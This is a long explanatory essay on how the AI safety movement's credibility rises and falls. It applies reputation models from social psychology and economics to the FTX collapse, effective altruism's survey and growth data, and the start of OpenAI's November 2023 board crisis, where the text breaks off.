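# Reputational shocks and the credibility of the AI safety movement

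## Credibility as something that can be gained and used up

The AI safety movement is a loose set of researchers, funders, advocacy groups and company staff who work to reduce catastrophic risks from advanced artificial intelligence. It has no membership or leader, and its people disagree about many things, including how likely a catastrophe is and whether anyone should build the most capable systems. They can achieve little of what they want on their own. Lawmakers would have to pass the rules, companies would have to hold back products, and donors would have to pay for research whose benefit, if it works, is that a catastrophe does not happen. The movement therefore depends heavily on whether other people believe its warnings.

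Much of the AI safety movement's early money and staff came from effective altruism (EA), a movement to do the most good with given money and time. An AFP explainer that The Standard carried in October 2026 traces EA's ideas to the philosopher Peter Singer, who argued in 1972 that anyone who would ruin their clothes to save a drowning child should also make sacrifices for strangers abroad. The charity evaluator GiveWell started in 2007, and the giving pledge Giving What We Can in 2009. EA's main causes are now global poverty, farmed animals and global catastrophic risk, which includes AI. EA also partly overlaps with rationalism, an online community that formed around Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has warned since the 2000s that a machine far cleverer than people might kill everyone. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, says he is not part of EA, though many of his friends,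 relatives and colleagues have ties to it. Outsiders do not always agree with insiders about who belongs to these groups, and that difference is central to several of the episodes below.

Seven episodes since 2022 have changed, or seemed able to change, how much outsiders trust the movement. In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, wiping out the fortune of Sam Bankman-Fried, a vocal champion of effective altruism. In March 2023 an open letter called for a pause in training the most powerful models, and critics later accused its signatories of raising a false alarm. In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, and took him back within days. In September 2024 California's governor vetoed the AI safety bill SB 1047, and a narrower law followed. New York's RAISE Act then became an issue in the 2026 elections. In April 2026 Altman's home was attacked.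 Later that year staff of AI companies issued public warnings, and a political campaign against effective altruism grew.

Credibility here means how far a given audience believes what a speaker says and is willing to act on it. The definition includes the audience because lawmakers, AI researchers, donors, the general public and the movement's own members know different things about a speaker and want different things from that speaker. The same event can therefore raise a speaker's credibility with one group and lower it with another.

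Influence, as distinct from credibility, is the change that advocates cause in other people's decisions, by whatever means. Advocates can gain influence through money and votes without being believed, and a senator who believes them may still vote with the party. Popularity is being liked. Fame is being known, and it is the easiest of these to count. When the researcher Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning that AI companies were gambling with people's lives, the post drew more than 100 million views, according to The Standard. That figure measures how often the post was displayed, but not how many readers believed it or whether any of them sat on a committee that could act.

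### Credits, debits and weirdness

The idea of standing as a bank balance comes from social psychology. Hollander (1958), in *Conformity, Status, and Idiosyncrasy Credit*, tried to explain why groups seem to choose leaders who conform to their norms and then allow those leaders to change the norms. Hollander proposed that a newcomer who conforms and shows competence first builds up idiosyncrasy credit, an accumulation of favourable impressions among the other members. The credit later lets the person deviate from what the group expects before the group imposes sanctions. Each deviation uses up some of the credit, and when none is left, the group no longer regards the person as a member.

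Several details of the scheme carry over to advocates. A person holds a separate balance in every group. Competence at the group's main task adds to the balance, and so do unrelated traits such as charm or status elsewhere, although members score liking and competence separately when asked to rate their peers. The amount an offence deducts depends on its gravity, its frequency and the existing balance, so the same act takes less from a high-status member than from a marginal one. A large balance does not guarantee influence, since its holder may never use it. Hollander also allowed that a leader who plays safe can lose standing if the group expects its leader to innovate.

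Hollander's scheme was conceptual and built partly on other people's experiments. He conceded that a single balance of credit held by a unified "they" only approximates reality.

EA arrived at much the same idea independently. The best-known version is a November 2014 post on EA's online forum, *You have a set amount of "Weirdness Points". Spend them wisely*, by Peter Wildeford, who then wrote under the name Peter Hurford. Wildeford (2014) argued that people take odd opinions less seriously, and that one odd opinion affects how they hear a person's other opinions. Someone who urges friends to give away half their income, go vegan, sign up for cryonics and demand open borders will meet resistance on all four, so Wildeford advised picking one and being conventional about the others. Wildeford added the connection to idiosyncrasy credits after a reader pointed it out.

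Wildeford's post, written eight years before FTX collapsed, also proposed that EA loosen its cluster of beliefs to keep one cause's reputation from affecting another's. For instance, EA could leave AI risk to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the research group that Yudkowsky co-founded, and say less about it in its own careers advice.

Wildeford called the evidence for all this not that strong, and commenters went further. Some said that sharing an unorthodox belief with someone makes that person more willing to hear the next one. Others said that early converts to a radical idea often judge content and care little for conventional presentation, so an advocate seeking them out should be willing to seem strange. A later commenter objected that "weird" combines judgements that should be kept separate, such as "unserious" and "untrustworthy". This is the strongest objection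 to the metaphor. A punk haircut and a broken promise may both reduce a speaker's credibility, but there is no reason to think they reduce the same kind of credibility or that the same conduct restores it. In 2022, before FTX failed that November, Wildeford returned to say that EA now had enough credibility to be weird, and doubted whether the post had done good on balance.

### A speaker whose motives are in doubt

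Hollander's credits measure how much deviation a group will tolerate. Belief is narrower, and economists have modelled it more directly. Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, considered someone who must decide whether to trust another party whose motives are uncertain. Promises do not help, because an untrustworthy party can make them too. A speaker becomes credible only through conduct, by repeatedly providing accurate and valuable information or useful service. Sobel also identified when a speaker benefits from using an accumulated reputation for a gain that will destroy it. In these models, a long clean record is good evidence of honesty but weaker than it looks, because a patient deceiver would have built the same record until deceiving became worthwhile.

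Sobel assumed that the well-meaning adviser tells the truth. Morris (2001) dropped that assumption in *Political Correctness*. In the model, an adviser sees an imperfect signal about the state of the world, which is either 0 or 1, and reports to a decision maker. A good adviser wants what the decision maker wants, while a bad one always wants the decision maker to choose a higher number. Because bad advisers report 1 more often, a report of 1 always lowers the adviser's reputation, whether or not it turns out to be correct. A good adviser who hopes to be heard on later questions therefore has a reason to report 0 after seeing a 1. If the future matters enough compared with the decision at hand, the reports stop depending on the evidence and the decision maker learns nothing from them.

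The adviser's concern for reputation also benefits the decision maker, because bad advisers restrain themselves and their early advice helps to expose them. Morris found that either benefit, or the loss of honest advice, could be the largest effect, depending on the values assumed in the model. The earlier working paper, Morris (1997), includes a version about competence. A capable scientist who sees something very surprising in the laboratory may do better to publish conservative findings first, because incompetent scientists see surprising things more often and the audience knows this.

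Anyone who warns about AI catastrophe to an audience that suspects they were already committed to regulation is in roughly the position of the good adviser in Morris's model. The model also implies that if advocates protect their credibility by never saying anything that could damage it, their reputation is of no use to anyone.

### The stock equation and an invented example

For one audience, the common idea fits in a line:

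C(t+1) = (1 − d) × C(t) + g(t) − l(t)

C(t) is credibility in the present period, d is the share that decays by the next one, and g(t) and l(t) are the gains and losses in between. Decay represents both forgetting and turnover, as when legislators retire and their successors have never heard of the speaker. Each audience needs its own equation.

If gains (g) and losses (l) are steady, credibility levels off at (g − l)/d, where d is the rate of decay. An organisation that earns a net 5 points a year, with decay of 10% a year, levels off at 50. The effect of every one-off shock fades in this equation, so a scandal that removes 20 points leaves a gap of 18 after a year and about 7 after ten.

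The equation does not explain why an event should count as a gain or a loss, or how large a one. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, supplies that. *The numbers that follow are invented.* An audience is 70% sure that a source is reliable. Reliable sources are right in 80% of their warnings, unreliable ones in 40%. The source issues a warning and it fails. A reliable source fails 20% of the time and an unreliable one 60%, so the audience's new belief is

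(0.7 × 0.2) / (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.6) = 0.14 / 0.32, or about 44%.

A correct warning then brings it back to 61%, and a second one to 76%. The pattern is easier to see in odds, which start at 7 to 3. Each failure divides the odds by three and each success doubles them, so one success doesn't fully make up for one failure. On a logarithmic scale, these changes are added instead of multiplied, which gives the stock equation with no decay.

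Hollander's point about high status also appears, at least near the top of the scale. A failure that lowers a source at 70% by 26 percentage points lowers a source at 95% by about 9.

In this example the audience doubts the source's competence. Suppose it instead doubts the source's motive, as in Morris's model. A sound source reads the evidence correctly 80% of the time and reports it honestly, while a biased one warns regardless of the evidence. The starting belief is again 70%, and the events are the same.

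| Event, in order | Audience doubts competence | Audience doubts motive |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 70% | 70% |
| A warning fails | 44% | 32% |
| A warning proves correct | 61% | 27% |
| A second warning proves correct | 76% | 23% |

In the right-hand column, the source's warnings prove correct twice, yet trust in it still falls because a biased source would have issued them too. A report that something is safe would restore trust in this case, because the biased source never makes one. Building a track record is therefore sound advice for a speaker whose judgement is in question, but it may do nothing if people doubt the speaker's motives.

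Both columns assume that the audience finds out how each warning turned out. The audience usually cannot find this out for warnings of human extinction, or cannot do so in time for it to be useful, so people judge the speaker on what they can see, such as smaller predictions, personal conduct and associates.

### When other people share the account

Hollander's member and Sobel's adviser each earn or lose their own standing. In *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (1993), a working paper whose journal version appeared in 1996, the economist Jean Tirole examines reputations that belong to a group. His argument starts from what outsiders can observe. If they saw each member's past conduct perfectly, they would learn nothing more from the group's record. If they saw none of it, members would have no reputational reason to behave well. When outsiders see individual records imperfectly, they also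 use the group's average conduct to judge each member. One member's conduct then changes what outsiders believe about the others. This is the mechanism behind spillover, a change in trust towards people who had no part in an event but are associated with those who did.

Tirole's main example is corruption. Some agents are always honest, some always cheat, and the rest, the opportunists, weigh the gain from a bribe against the harm to their future reputation. Employers give the better jobs to agents they trust, but have only some chance of discovering that an agent has cheated before. Suppose the reward for cheating rises for a single period and then returns to normal. The opportunists who cheated go on cheating, because their records are already damaged and they have little left to protect. Newcomers arrive with clean records, but employers cannot tell them from the older agents and suspect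 everybody. If the suspicion lasts long enough, newcomers no longer benefit from honesty either, and they cheat too. In Tirole's example the economy never recovers by itself, and a short crackdown has no lasting effect, because breaking the pattern takes a minimum number of consecutive periods without corruption.

Levin (2009), in *The Dynamics of Collective Reputation*, added random shocks to the model and found that a group can keep a good reputation when conditions worsen, or a poor one when they improve.

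The permanent damage Tirole describes contradicts the stock equation, in which every shock fades. To reconcile the two, gains must depend on the current level of credibility. A distrusted group gets fewer chances to show that it deserves trust, so g falls when C falls. Whether this holds for the AI safety movement is an empirical question. In Tirole's account, the damage persists because newcomers start cheating when honesty no longer benefits them, but a safety researcher who meets suspicion after FTX does not start committing fraud. A closer analogue would be careful people leaving or never joining, which would worsen the average conduct of those who remain.

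Tirole distinguished groups that control their membership, such as a car maker that can dismiss a careless worker, from groups that do not. The AI safety movement matches the second kind, since it has no formal membership and so cannot expel anyone. It can only say that somebody was never really part of it, and an audience that cannot see individuals' conduct clearly has little reason to believe that.

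According to an argument that has circulated within EA, growth makes this worse, because a larger movement has more misconduct in total and each scandal harms more bystanders. Suppose each of N members does one unit of good a year, each scandal multiplies everyone's effectiveness by a factor K below one, and there are s scandals per member per year. Total output is N × K^(sN), which peaks at N = 1/(s × ln(1/K)). At an illustrative rate of one scandal a year for every 10,000 members, the best size is about 195,000 people if each scandal reduces everyone's effectiveness by 5%, and about 14,000 if each scandal halves it.

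The conclusion therefore depends on K, which nobody has measured, and on the rate at which scandals arrive. Misconduct usually becomes a scandal for the group only when a prominent person commits it, and the number of prominent people grows more slowly than membership. If scandals rise only with the logarithm of size and are mild enough, the peak disappears and growth always helps. Diminishing returns weaken the case for growth, since the thousandth recruit probably finds less valuable work than the tenth. The formula also counts the damage from each scandal for only one year, which is too little if Tirole is right about how long suspicion lasts. It is somewhat reassuring that feminists and environmentalists won a great deal while large parts of society thought badly of them.

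### The view that credibility grows with use

Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, has argued that frank warnings tend to build credibility, although talk of points and balances suggests that they use it up. MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, which he wrote in 2025 before publishing a book with Yudkowsky, argues that listeners take their cue from the speaker, so someone who sounds ashamed of a belief invites others to treat it as shameful. It also argues that diluting a warning does further harm, because people notice when a speaker alleges a threat to everyone's life but asks only for annual reports, and they conclude that the speaker is hiding something.

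Soares's evidence was the reception of the book, which does not soften its message. The authors asked seven national security professionals for an endorsement. Five praised the book strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one cited lack of time. Soares acknowledged that the responses he cited were filtered. Cold letters to celebrities mostly went unanswered, and most people working in AI declined to comment. Some members of Congress praised the book in private but would not do so in public, so its credibility with them brought no visible influence.

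A friend of Soares who had helped draft SB 1047 thought the bill failed because it was slightly too controversial. Soares thought it failed because politicians never understood that it was about extinction and saw it as ordinary regulation of a young industry. He concedes in his essay that the bill's defeat fits both views and so does not settle which is right. The friend was impressed by the endorsements but still held that courage working in 2025 does not show that it would have worked in 2023.

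Readers who replied to *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* mostly accepted its advice against sounding ashamed but resisted the rest. One thought speakers shouldn't present a claim as obvious to people who don't find it obvious, because those people then wonder whether the speaker thinks they are idiots. Soares himself says the content should be blunt but the manner can be polite.

The invented example gives the growth view some support. Before a warning resolves, an audience that is 70% sure a source is reliable expects, on average, to be 70% sure afterwards. But a reliable source can expect the audience's confidence to rise to about 75%, while an unreliable one can expect it to fall to about 59%. In this example, issuing a warning does not in itself reduce credibility. Speakers who are usually right gain credibility by speaking, and staying silent leaves it unchanged. The spending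 view needs the further premise that the audience trusts a speaker less for making a certain kind of claim, before any outcome is known. Morris's model provides this premise for audiences that suspect bias, so both views may be right about different audiences.

Endorsements cannot show whether blunt warnings use up credibility or build it, because they record how people responded to a first request, and the claim that warnings use up credibility is about the second. A proper test would randomly assign comparable legislative staff to a blunt or a hedged version of the same briefing, then present them some weeks later with an unrelated proposal from the same organisation. If blunt warnings use up credibility, the staff who heard one should be harder to persuade the second time, and harder still after several. If blunt warnings build it, those staff should be easier to persuade, including the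 ones who began as sceptics. Random assignment matters because advocates tend to be frank with people they expect to agree, and because opinion about AI has been shifting anyway, which makes whatever style is in use look more effective than it is. Without an experiment, the most useful evidence would come from legislators who deal with the same advocates on one bill after another, and would cover whether the second meeting was harder to get than the first and what had been said in between.

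## The collapse of FTX, November 2022

The first of the seven episodes began outside AI, at FTX, an exchange where customers traded cryptocurrencies and kept money on deposit. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had promised to give away a fortune once estimated at more than $22 billion. Over about ten days in early November 2022, it emerged that FTX was in desperate trouble, and it filed for bankruptcy on 11 November. A jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud.

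Bankman-Fried was involved in effective altruism (EA) before he became rich. Kahn (2022), in *Sam Bankman-Fried pledged billions to charity*, reported that he often told journalists he had gone into finance only because of "earning to give", the EA idea that a young person can do good by taking a highly paid job and donating much of the income. He gave the same reason for moving into crypto. Will MacAskill, the Oxford philosopher who co-founded EA, was close to him and advised his main charitable fund.

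EA organisations had also promoted Bankman-Fried. *How has FTX's collapse impacted EA?* (AnonymousEAForumAccount, 2023) and the discussion below it list examples. The careers charity 80,000 Hours featured him on its home page for several years in the 2010s and again when FTX failed, and MacAskill had praised him in print for being a vegan who drove a Corolla. One commenter thought the promotion mattered less than it seemed to, because Bankman-Fried was already famous and kept telling people he was an effective altruist.

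MacAskill acknowledged that week that some of FTX's goodwill came from its association with ideas he had spent his career promoting, and wrote that he was ashamed if that goodwill had "laundered fraud". He and the director of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which runs the movement's conferences, online forum and newsletter, both argued that anyone involved in fraud had abandoned EA's principles. Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder and EA's other very large donor, was less willing to separate EA from Bankman-Fried's conduct. He wrote that EA had either encouraged that conduct or given Bankman-Fried a convenient rationalisation for it, and that either was bad.

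People could lose trust in EA's leaders for poor judgement if the leaders had been deceived, or for something worse if they had kept praising a donor they had reason to doubt. AnonymousEAForumAccount argued that some leaders had heard concerns about Bankman-Fried from co-founders of Alameda Research, his trading firm, well before 2022, but that nobody could reasonably have expected them to foresee the scale of the fraud. There was also a precedent in Ben Delo, a founder of the crypto exchange BitMEX, who had pledged much of his wealth and given to EA causes before US prosecutors indicted him in 2020.

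### The money that disappeared

Bankman-Fried's giving to AI safety went mainly through the FTX Future Fund, which opened in February 2022. The fund planned to distribute at least $100 million that year and thought it could give up to $1 billion. Its areas of interest included the safe development of AI.

The best figures come from the fund's own *Future Fund June 2022 Update* (Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues, 2022), which reports 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million in its first four months. Artificial intelligence received 76 of them, worth $20 million, or 15% of the money. Biological risk and recovery from catastrophe received $30 million, and effective altruism received $34 million.

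Most of the AI grants were small, and people outside the fund's staff picked them. The fund had given more than 100 of these "regrantors" budgets of $100,000 to a few million dollars to grant as they saw fit, subject to a quick check, and they made 60 of the 76 AI grants. The largest listed was $5 million for Ought, which was building a research assistant on top of a language model. Others included $1.5 million for a Cornell mathematician's work on alignment theory, $1 million for the Federation of American Scientists to study AI policy and skilled immigration for three years, and up to $250,000 to rerun a well-known survey of AI researchers. More than 20 students received between $3,000 and $20,000 for summer projects, mostly in AI safety.

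By 1 September the total awarded had reached $160 million, according to Kahn. *Future Fund*, an entry in the EA Forum's wiki, puts the grants made over the fund's life at around $100 million. The difference is probably money that was promised but never paid. The fund's team resigned on the day FTX went bankrupt and warned that the fund would be unable to honour many grants. People who had received money after 11 August might also have to return it to the bankruptcy estate.

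The larger loss was money that the Future Fund had not yet promised to anyone. If the fund had reached its upper figure of $1 billion a year and kept AI's share at 15%, it would have spent about $150 million a year on AI. Open Philanthropy, Moskovitz's foundation and probably the field's largest funder, spent about $46 million on AI safety in 2023. The $150 million estimate is generous, since the wealth behind the fund was partly fictitious, but organisations had begun hiring and planning on something like it.

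All of this would have happened even if Bankman-Fried had been honest and his business had simply failed. A funder's bankruptcy leaves its grantees with less money whatever anyone thinks of them, and this loss of funding could have caused many of the changes people later attributed to EA's damaged reputation.

### What members and outsiders told researchers

*FTX Community Response Survey Results*, by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation close to EA, has the fullest evidence about EA's own members. Rethink Priorities designed the questions with CEA, one of the organisations whose reputation was in question. Its annual survey of the community was already open when FTX failed, and in December 2022 the researchers added a section on the crisis. 1,012 people answered that section as part of the survey, and another 300 who had already finished the main survey answered it separately.

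Respondents rated their satisfaction with the community out of 10 at the time of the survey, and also rated their satisfaction at the start of November as they recalled it. The average fell by 0.54 and the median from 8 to 7, which is probably why later summaries give a drop of 0.5 to 1 point. Of the 951 people with both ratings, 53% reported no change, 43% a decline and 4% an increase. Two-thirds of the declines were by a single point.

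The answers about trust are more informative than the satisfaction score. Among respondents, 31% had lost substantial trust in EA public figures or leaders other than FTX and Alameda staff, and 38% were less likely to associate themselves with EA in public. The crisis left 58% with concerns about EA's central organisations and 48% with concerns about the people leading them, but only 25% with new concerns about EA's principles. The tendency to blame people and institutions more than ideas was strongest among the most engaged members.

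The shock was weakest among the members most likely to work on AI. The more weight respondents gave to long-term causes, which include AI risk, the less concerned they were on every question. They also reported more trust in the central organisations and less reluctance to be associated with EA.

Surveys of members miss people who have left. Rethink Priorities pointed out that the results could also be biased the other way, since angry members may be more eager to reply.

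The same team surveyed the community again a year later, and 398 people responded between 11 December 2023 and 3 January 2024. Average satisfaction was 6.77, slightly below the 6.99 measured just after the collapse. People remembered being less satisfied in late 2022 than they had said at the time, so satisfaction may have reached its lowest point some months into 2023, as more details emerged, and then partly recovered. FTX was no longer the main grievance among those who explained their dissatisfaction, 13% of whom called it a very important reason, compared with 22% for how EA chooses between causes. But 31% had stopped using the name "EA" while still promoting its projects or ideas, and 15% had stopped promoting EA for a time.

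By contrast, Ben West, CEA's interim managing director, concluded in June 2023 that the crash had not changed outsiders' sentiment towards EA very much overall. He was introducing a collection of survey results, *How has FTX's collapse affected public perception of EA?* Between November 2022 and February 2023, Rethink Priorities had asked university students what they thought effective altruism meant and where they had first heard of it. Of the 233 who had encountered it, 13 (5.6%) mentioned FTX or Bankman-Fried. CEA also asked the organisers of student EA groups how worried they were about their reputation on campus, and the average was 3.8 out of 10. Two organisers brought up FTX, and both said they had seen no effect from it.

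Asking students to define EA was a weak test of its reputation. Their answers showed what came to mind first, and a student could have thought less of EA because of FTX without saying so in a definition. One reader of the results made this point and suggested asking people whether they had concerns about EA and what those were.

Rethink Priorities' *How many people have heard of effective altruism?* provides a baseline for public awareness before the collapse, from an April 2022 survey of 6,130 people weighted to match the US population. About 19% claimed to have heard of EA, but after the strictest checks the researchers estimated that only 2.6% of US adults really had. They surveyed another 1,300 people in October 2023. *Are 1 in 5 Americans familiar with EA?* (2023) reports that 16% claimed to know the term, falling to 3% after checks and 1% on a stricter reading. The checks are necessary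 because people like to seem informed. Over 12% also claimed to have heard of "globally neutral advocacy", a phrase the researchers had made up.

A separate survey round in February and March 2023 measured attitudes toward EA. About 99% of Americans who were aware of EA did not mention FTX, and their opinion of EA was positive, possibly slightly more so than before. The few who knew of both thought much less of EA, by about 1.5 standard deviations, but that estimate is very uncertain because the group was so small.

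The same contrast appeared two years later in *Wave 2 of Pulse* (Elsey and Moss, 2025), a survey of about 5,600 US adults. In that sample, 16% had heard of FTX and 20% of Bankman-Fried, but only 1% to 2% really knew what effective altruism (EA) was. Within that small group, people who had heard of FTX gave EA an average rating of about 4.5, against 5.5 for the rest. The gap may overstate how much learning about FTX would lower an admirer's opinion of EA because, as Elsey noted, some critics may have known EA only through news about the fraud.

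### What people did

Ten months of data on people's behaviour gave a gloomier picture than the opinion surveys. In October 2023, AnonymousEAForumAccount collected the public figures on EA's growth and compared them before and after the bankruptcy.

| Measure | Before the collapse | After the collapse |
|---|---|---|
| EA Newsletter subscribers, net change per month | gain of 289 (June 2020 to November 2022) | loss of 153 (December 2022 to September 2023) |
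| New pledges to Giving What We Can | 2022 as the baseline | about 70% fewer in 2023 |
| Monthly donors through EA Funds | more than a year earlier, in every month on record | 10% fewer than a year earlier in early 2023, 20% fewer by September |
| Rise in those donors from November to December | 36% on average over five years | 6% in 2022 |
| Logged-in users of the EA Forum | up 143% in the year to October 2022 | unchanged in the year to August 2023 |

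The people who ran these programmes replied in detail, and most of their corrections lowered the estimate of the damage without eliminating it. Luke Freeman, who led Giving What We Can, agreed that FTX had done much more harm than EA generally recognised. He thought the 70% figure was too high, because pledges come in bursts after events such as a popular podcast or MacAskill's 2022 book, and 2022 had many such events. Still, his daily records showed new pledges and donors dropping sharply in mid-November.

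Freeman gave three causes. The board overseeing his organisation had told it to pause its end-of-year campaigns as part of the legal response to the crisis. Falling markets had already reduced large gifts from people in technology and finance. Existing pledgers, who normally recruit new ones, had also become unwilling to speak up, and this worried him most. They were the people most likely to have followed the scandal.

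Angelina Li of CEA corrected an error in the newsletter data that had understated the latest subscriber numbers. The total had been flat since mid-2023, not falling. West added that CEA and many other EA organisations had cut back their outreach after the collapse, so some of the engagement lost because of FTX was due to reduced outreach rather than disillusionment. He still thought that most people did not know what EA was, that the few who did were mildly positive, and that FTX had not changed either fact much. He suspected that he and the analyst were answering different questions.

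At 80,000 Hours, website visits, new newsletter subscriptions, podcast listening and applications for advice all dipped in the first half of 2023 and had recovered by the third quarter. A member of its outreach team thought the FTX collapse was plausibly one important reason for the dip. But the charity had also spent little on marketing at the end of 2022, and the months before the collapse had been unusually good. She read the wider data as a return to a normal rate of growth.

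That reading fits the forum figures better than the alternatives do. The number of donors through EA Funds had risen year on year for as long as the fund had existed, but in the first full month after the bankruptcy it was lower than a year earlier. Inflation and the crypto slump are poor explanations for the timing, since US inflation had been high since 2021 and Bitcoin had lost about two-thirds of its value before FTX failed.

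West said in the exchange that he expected the next community survey to show opinions moving back towards their level before the crisis, and that CEA might change some of its priorities if he thought otherwise. The December survey found satisfaction slightly lower than the year before.

### How both readings can be right

West described a public that had barely heard of effective altruism (EA), while the anonymous analyst described people who had already joined it or were thinking of joining. Tirole's account of collective reputation explains why the two groups should react differently. One member's misconduct lowers trust in the others only if the audience knows that the group exists and that the offender belonged to it. Far more Americans knew of FTX than of EA, so most had no opinion of EA to revise.

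Members knew both facts and much more. They could ask who had vouched for Bankman-Fried, what those people had been told and why they went quiet afterwards. Leaders cited legal advice for their silence, an explanation some members found hard to accept. One complained in mid-2023 that six months had passed without any major change or public reflection by leaders.

Some people know EA reasonably well but do not belong to it, such as AI researchers, academics in related fields and technology workers in San Francisco. These were the people AI safety advocates most needed to persuade. In 2023, someone asked West whether anybody planned to survey these groups. He knew of no such plans but thought a survey would be useful. The questioner guessed that opinion of EA could be worse in these groups than among either members or the public. The guess is reasonable, because these people knew enough to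 connect EA with the fraud and had no loyalty to EA to soften their judgement.

Attitudes and behaviour can also differ within one audience. Someone about to pledge a tenth of their income for life may still think well of EA after a scandal but put off the decision. That person would count as positive in a survey but be missing from the pledge figures.

### Did FTX reduce influence on AI policy?

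People in AI safety often say that FTX weakened them in government. The June 2023 collection of surveys contains only hearsay about this. *How has FTX's collapse affected public perception of EA?* mentions claims that people working in policy were "unusually spooked" by FTX. It describes this as plausible, although West suspected that effective altruists in policy overestimate how much outsiders care about EA's troubles. Neither the claims nor West's doubt was based on asking legislators' staff.

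There are reasons to expect a stronger reaction in government than among the public. Elsey and Moss found that awareness of EA rises with income and education and is higher among people who attended one of a few top-ranked universities, which describes political advisers better than the average voter. Political offices also worry about appearances, so a senator's staff may accept what a researcher tells them about AI and still not want the senator's name next to a group that newspapers link to a fraud.

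The effect of FTX's collapse on advocates' influence is hard to isolate because OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, 19 days after the bankruptcy, and attention to the risks of AI rose through 2023. Comparing advocates' influence before and after November 2022 measures both events together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that advocates had 100 meetings with officials in 2022, that ChatGPT alone would have doubled that to 200 in 2023, and that the collapse of FTX reduced the 200 by a quarter, to 150. Their calendars would show 50% growth, with no record of the 50 meetings lost because of FTX.

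A commenter called Jason made a similar argument about EA's own figures. Anyone who had known in September 2022 that public concern about AI was about to rise sharply would have predicted faster growth for EA. Flat numbers in such a year are like a company's share price staying level while the rest of its industry gains 35%. On this view, comparing EA's figures with past trends understates the harm.

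One way to separate the effects of FTX's collapse from those of the new interest in AI is to compare work likely to benefit from that interest with work unlikely to. Most of the evidence is rough, but it points in a consistent direction. People raising money for EA projects in 2023 thought that fundraising for particular causes had hardly suffered, apart from the loss of FTX's money, while fundraising to build the EA movement had suffered mildly to moderately. One organisation reported more interest from donors than before, possibly because long-term risks were in the news. General pledges and donations through EA Funds fell. 80,000 Hours, which had long ranked AI among the world's most pressing problems, recovered within a year. By its own account, it also had the largest outreach team of any EA organisation, so marketing may explain as much of the recovery as interest in AI does.

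This limited evidence suggests that FTX's collapse damaged the name "effective altruism" more than the cause of AI safety. Members who dropped the name but kept promoting the ideas seem to have concluded the same. If so, advocates with no visible connection to EA may have lost little credibility, while those with "effective altruism" on their CVs may have lost more. A good test would compare how the same congressional offices received both groups in 2022 and 2023. Both would have benefited from ChatGPT's release, but only the advocates linked to EA would have been associated with FTX.

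Advocates probably had less influence in 2023 than they would have had without the fraud, because the Future Fund, which had begun paying for AI policy work, disappeared and a sizeable minority of the movement became reluctant to speak in the movement's name. The size of this loss is unknown. It is harder to argue that their influence fell below its level before the collapse, because few politicians were thinking about catastrophic risks from AI in October 2022.

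### Recovery in 2025 and 2026

*CEA is growing again* (Li, McCurdy et al., 2026) reported that engagement with the Centre for Effective Altruism's (CEA) programmes fell moderately in 2023 and 2024. In 2025 it grew by 20% to 25% at every level, from casual readers to people in jobs CEA considers high-impact, against a target of 7.5% to 10%. Attendance at the main EA Global conferences rose from 2,294 to 2,943, while CEA's spending rose by only 0.4% on a like-for-like basis.

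These figures measure CEA's own programmes, and part of the growth came from offering more. CEA held nine regional summits instead of three, moved a conference to New York and sent more email. It had more than halved its staff time on the EA Forum, where the number of people who logged in hardly changed, at about 11,400. The growth therefore shows that people came when CEA invited them, which it had largely stopped doing after the collapse. It is weaker evidence that trust returned by itself.

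Pledges, which had fallen most, also grew. Giving What We Can recorded 24% more new 10% pledges in 2025 than in 2024, and 43% more trial pledges. After a 70% fall, the rate of new pledges would have to more than triple to return to its old level, so a year of 24% growth still leaves it far below that level, even if Freeman was right that the fall was smaller.

In *Building sustainable momentum*, their progress report on 2025, CEA's chief executive, Zachary Robinson, and his chief of staff thought the public's view of EA had "at least stabilized", but did not claim credit for this. Their efforts to improve EA's image outside the movement had not yet produced much, and some candidates for communications jobs were nervous about taking on a damaged brand. They saw a clear improvement inside the movement, where morale was well above its level in 2023 and 2024 and more people were willing to be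 known as effective altruists. One applicant had avoided putting EA on her CV until an April Fools' post mocking people who call themselves merely "EA-adjacent" embarrassed her into applying.

Surveys show no clear change in public opinion of EA. In *Pulse 2024*, 51% of the Americans who clearly knew what EA was viewed it positively and 38% negatively. In 2025 Elsey and Moss put the positive share at 65% to 70% and the negative share at 20% to 28%, depending on how strictly they tested knowledge, but so few people qualified that the difference could be due to chance. Awareness of FTX fell from about 19% to 16% between the summer of 2024 and the spring of 2025. This is the decay in the stock equation, and here it helps EA. A new trigger could reverse it, and CEA was preparing for a possible one, a Netflix series about FTX called *The Altruists*.

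By the autumn of 2026 EA was larger and much better known. AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) reported that FTX had "badly damaged" the movement, but that it was growing again. "We're on an up right now," Robinson told the agency, pointing to attendance at the October conference in New York. He saw the new scrutiny as a chance to explain EA to people who were newly curious about it. Much of that curiosity came from attacks by the Trump administration and prominent investors, who complained mainly about AI regulation.

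## The firing and return of Sam Altman at OpenAI, November 2023

On 17 November 2023, just over a year after FTX filed for bankruptcy, OpenAI's board fired the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. Four days later it agreed to take him back, and the two directors with the closest ties to effective altruism (EA) lost their seats. Unlike the FTX scandal, which was about a donor, this crisis was about who controls a leading AI company, and it left people worried about AI risk with less control than they had before.

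OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit with the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any cognitive task a person can, benefits all of humanity. It restructured in 2019 to raise capital, and Microsoft eventually invested $13 billion in the profit-making arm, but the nonprofit's board still governed the whole organisation. When OpenAI (2023) announced the firing, it explained that most directors were independent and that the independent directors held no equity. In principle, the board could overrule investors and staff if the mission required it.

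Three of the board's six members worked at OpenAI: Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley; and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

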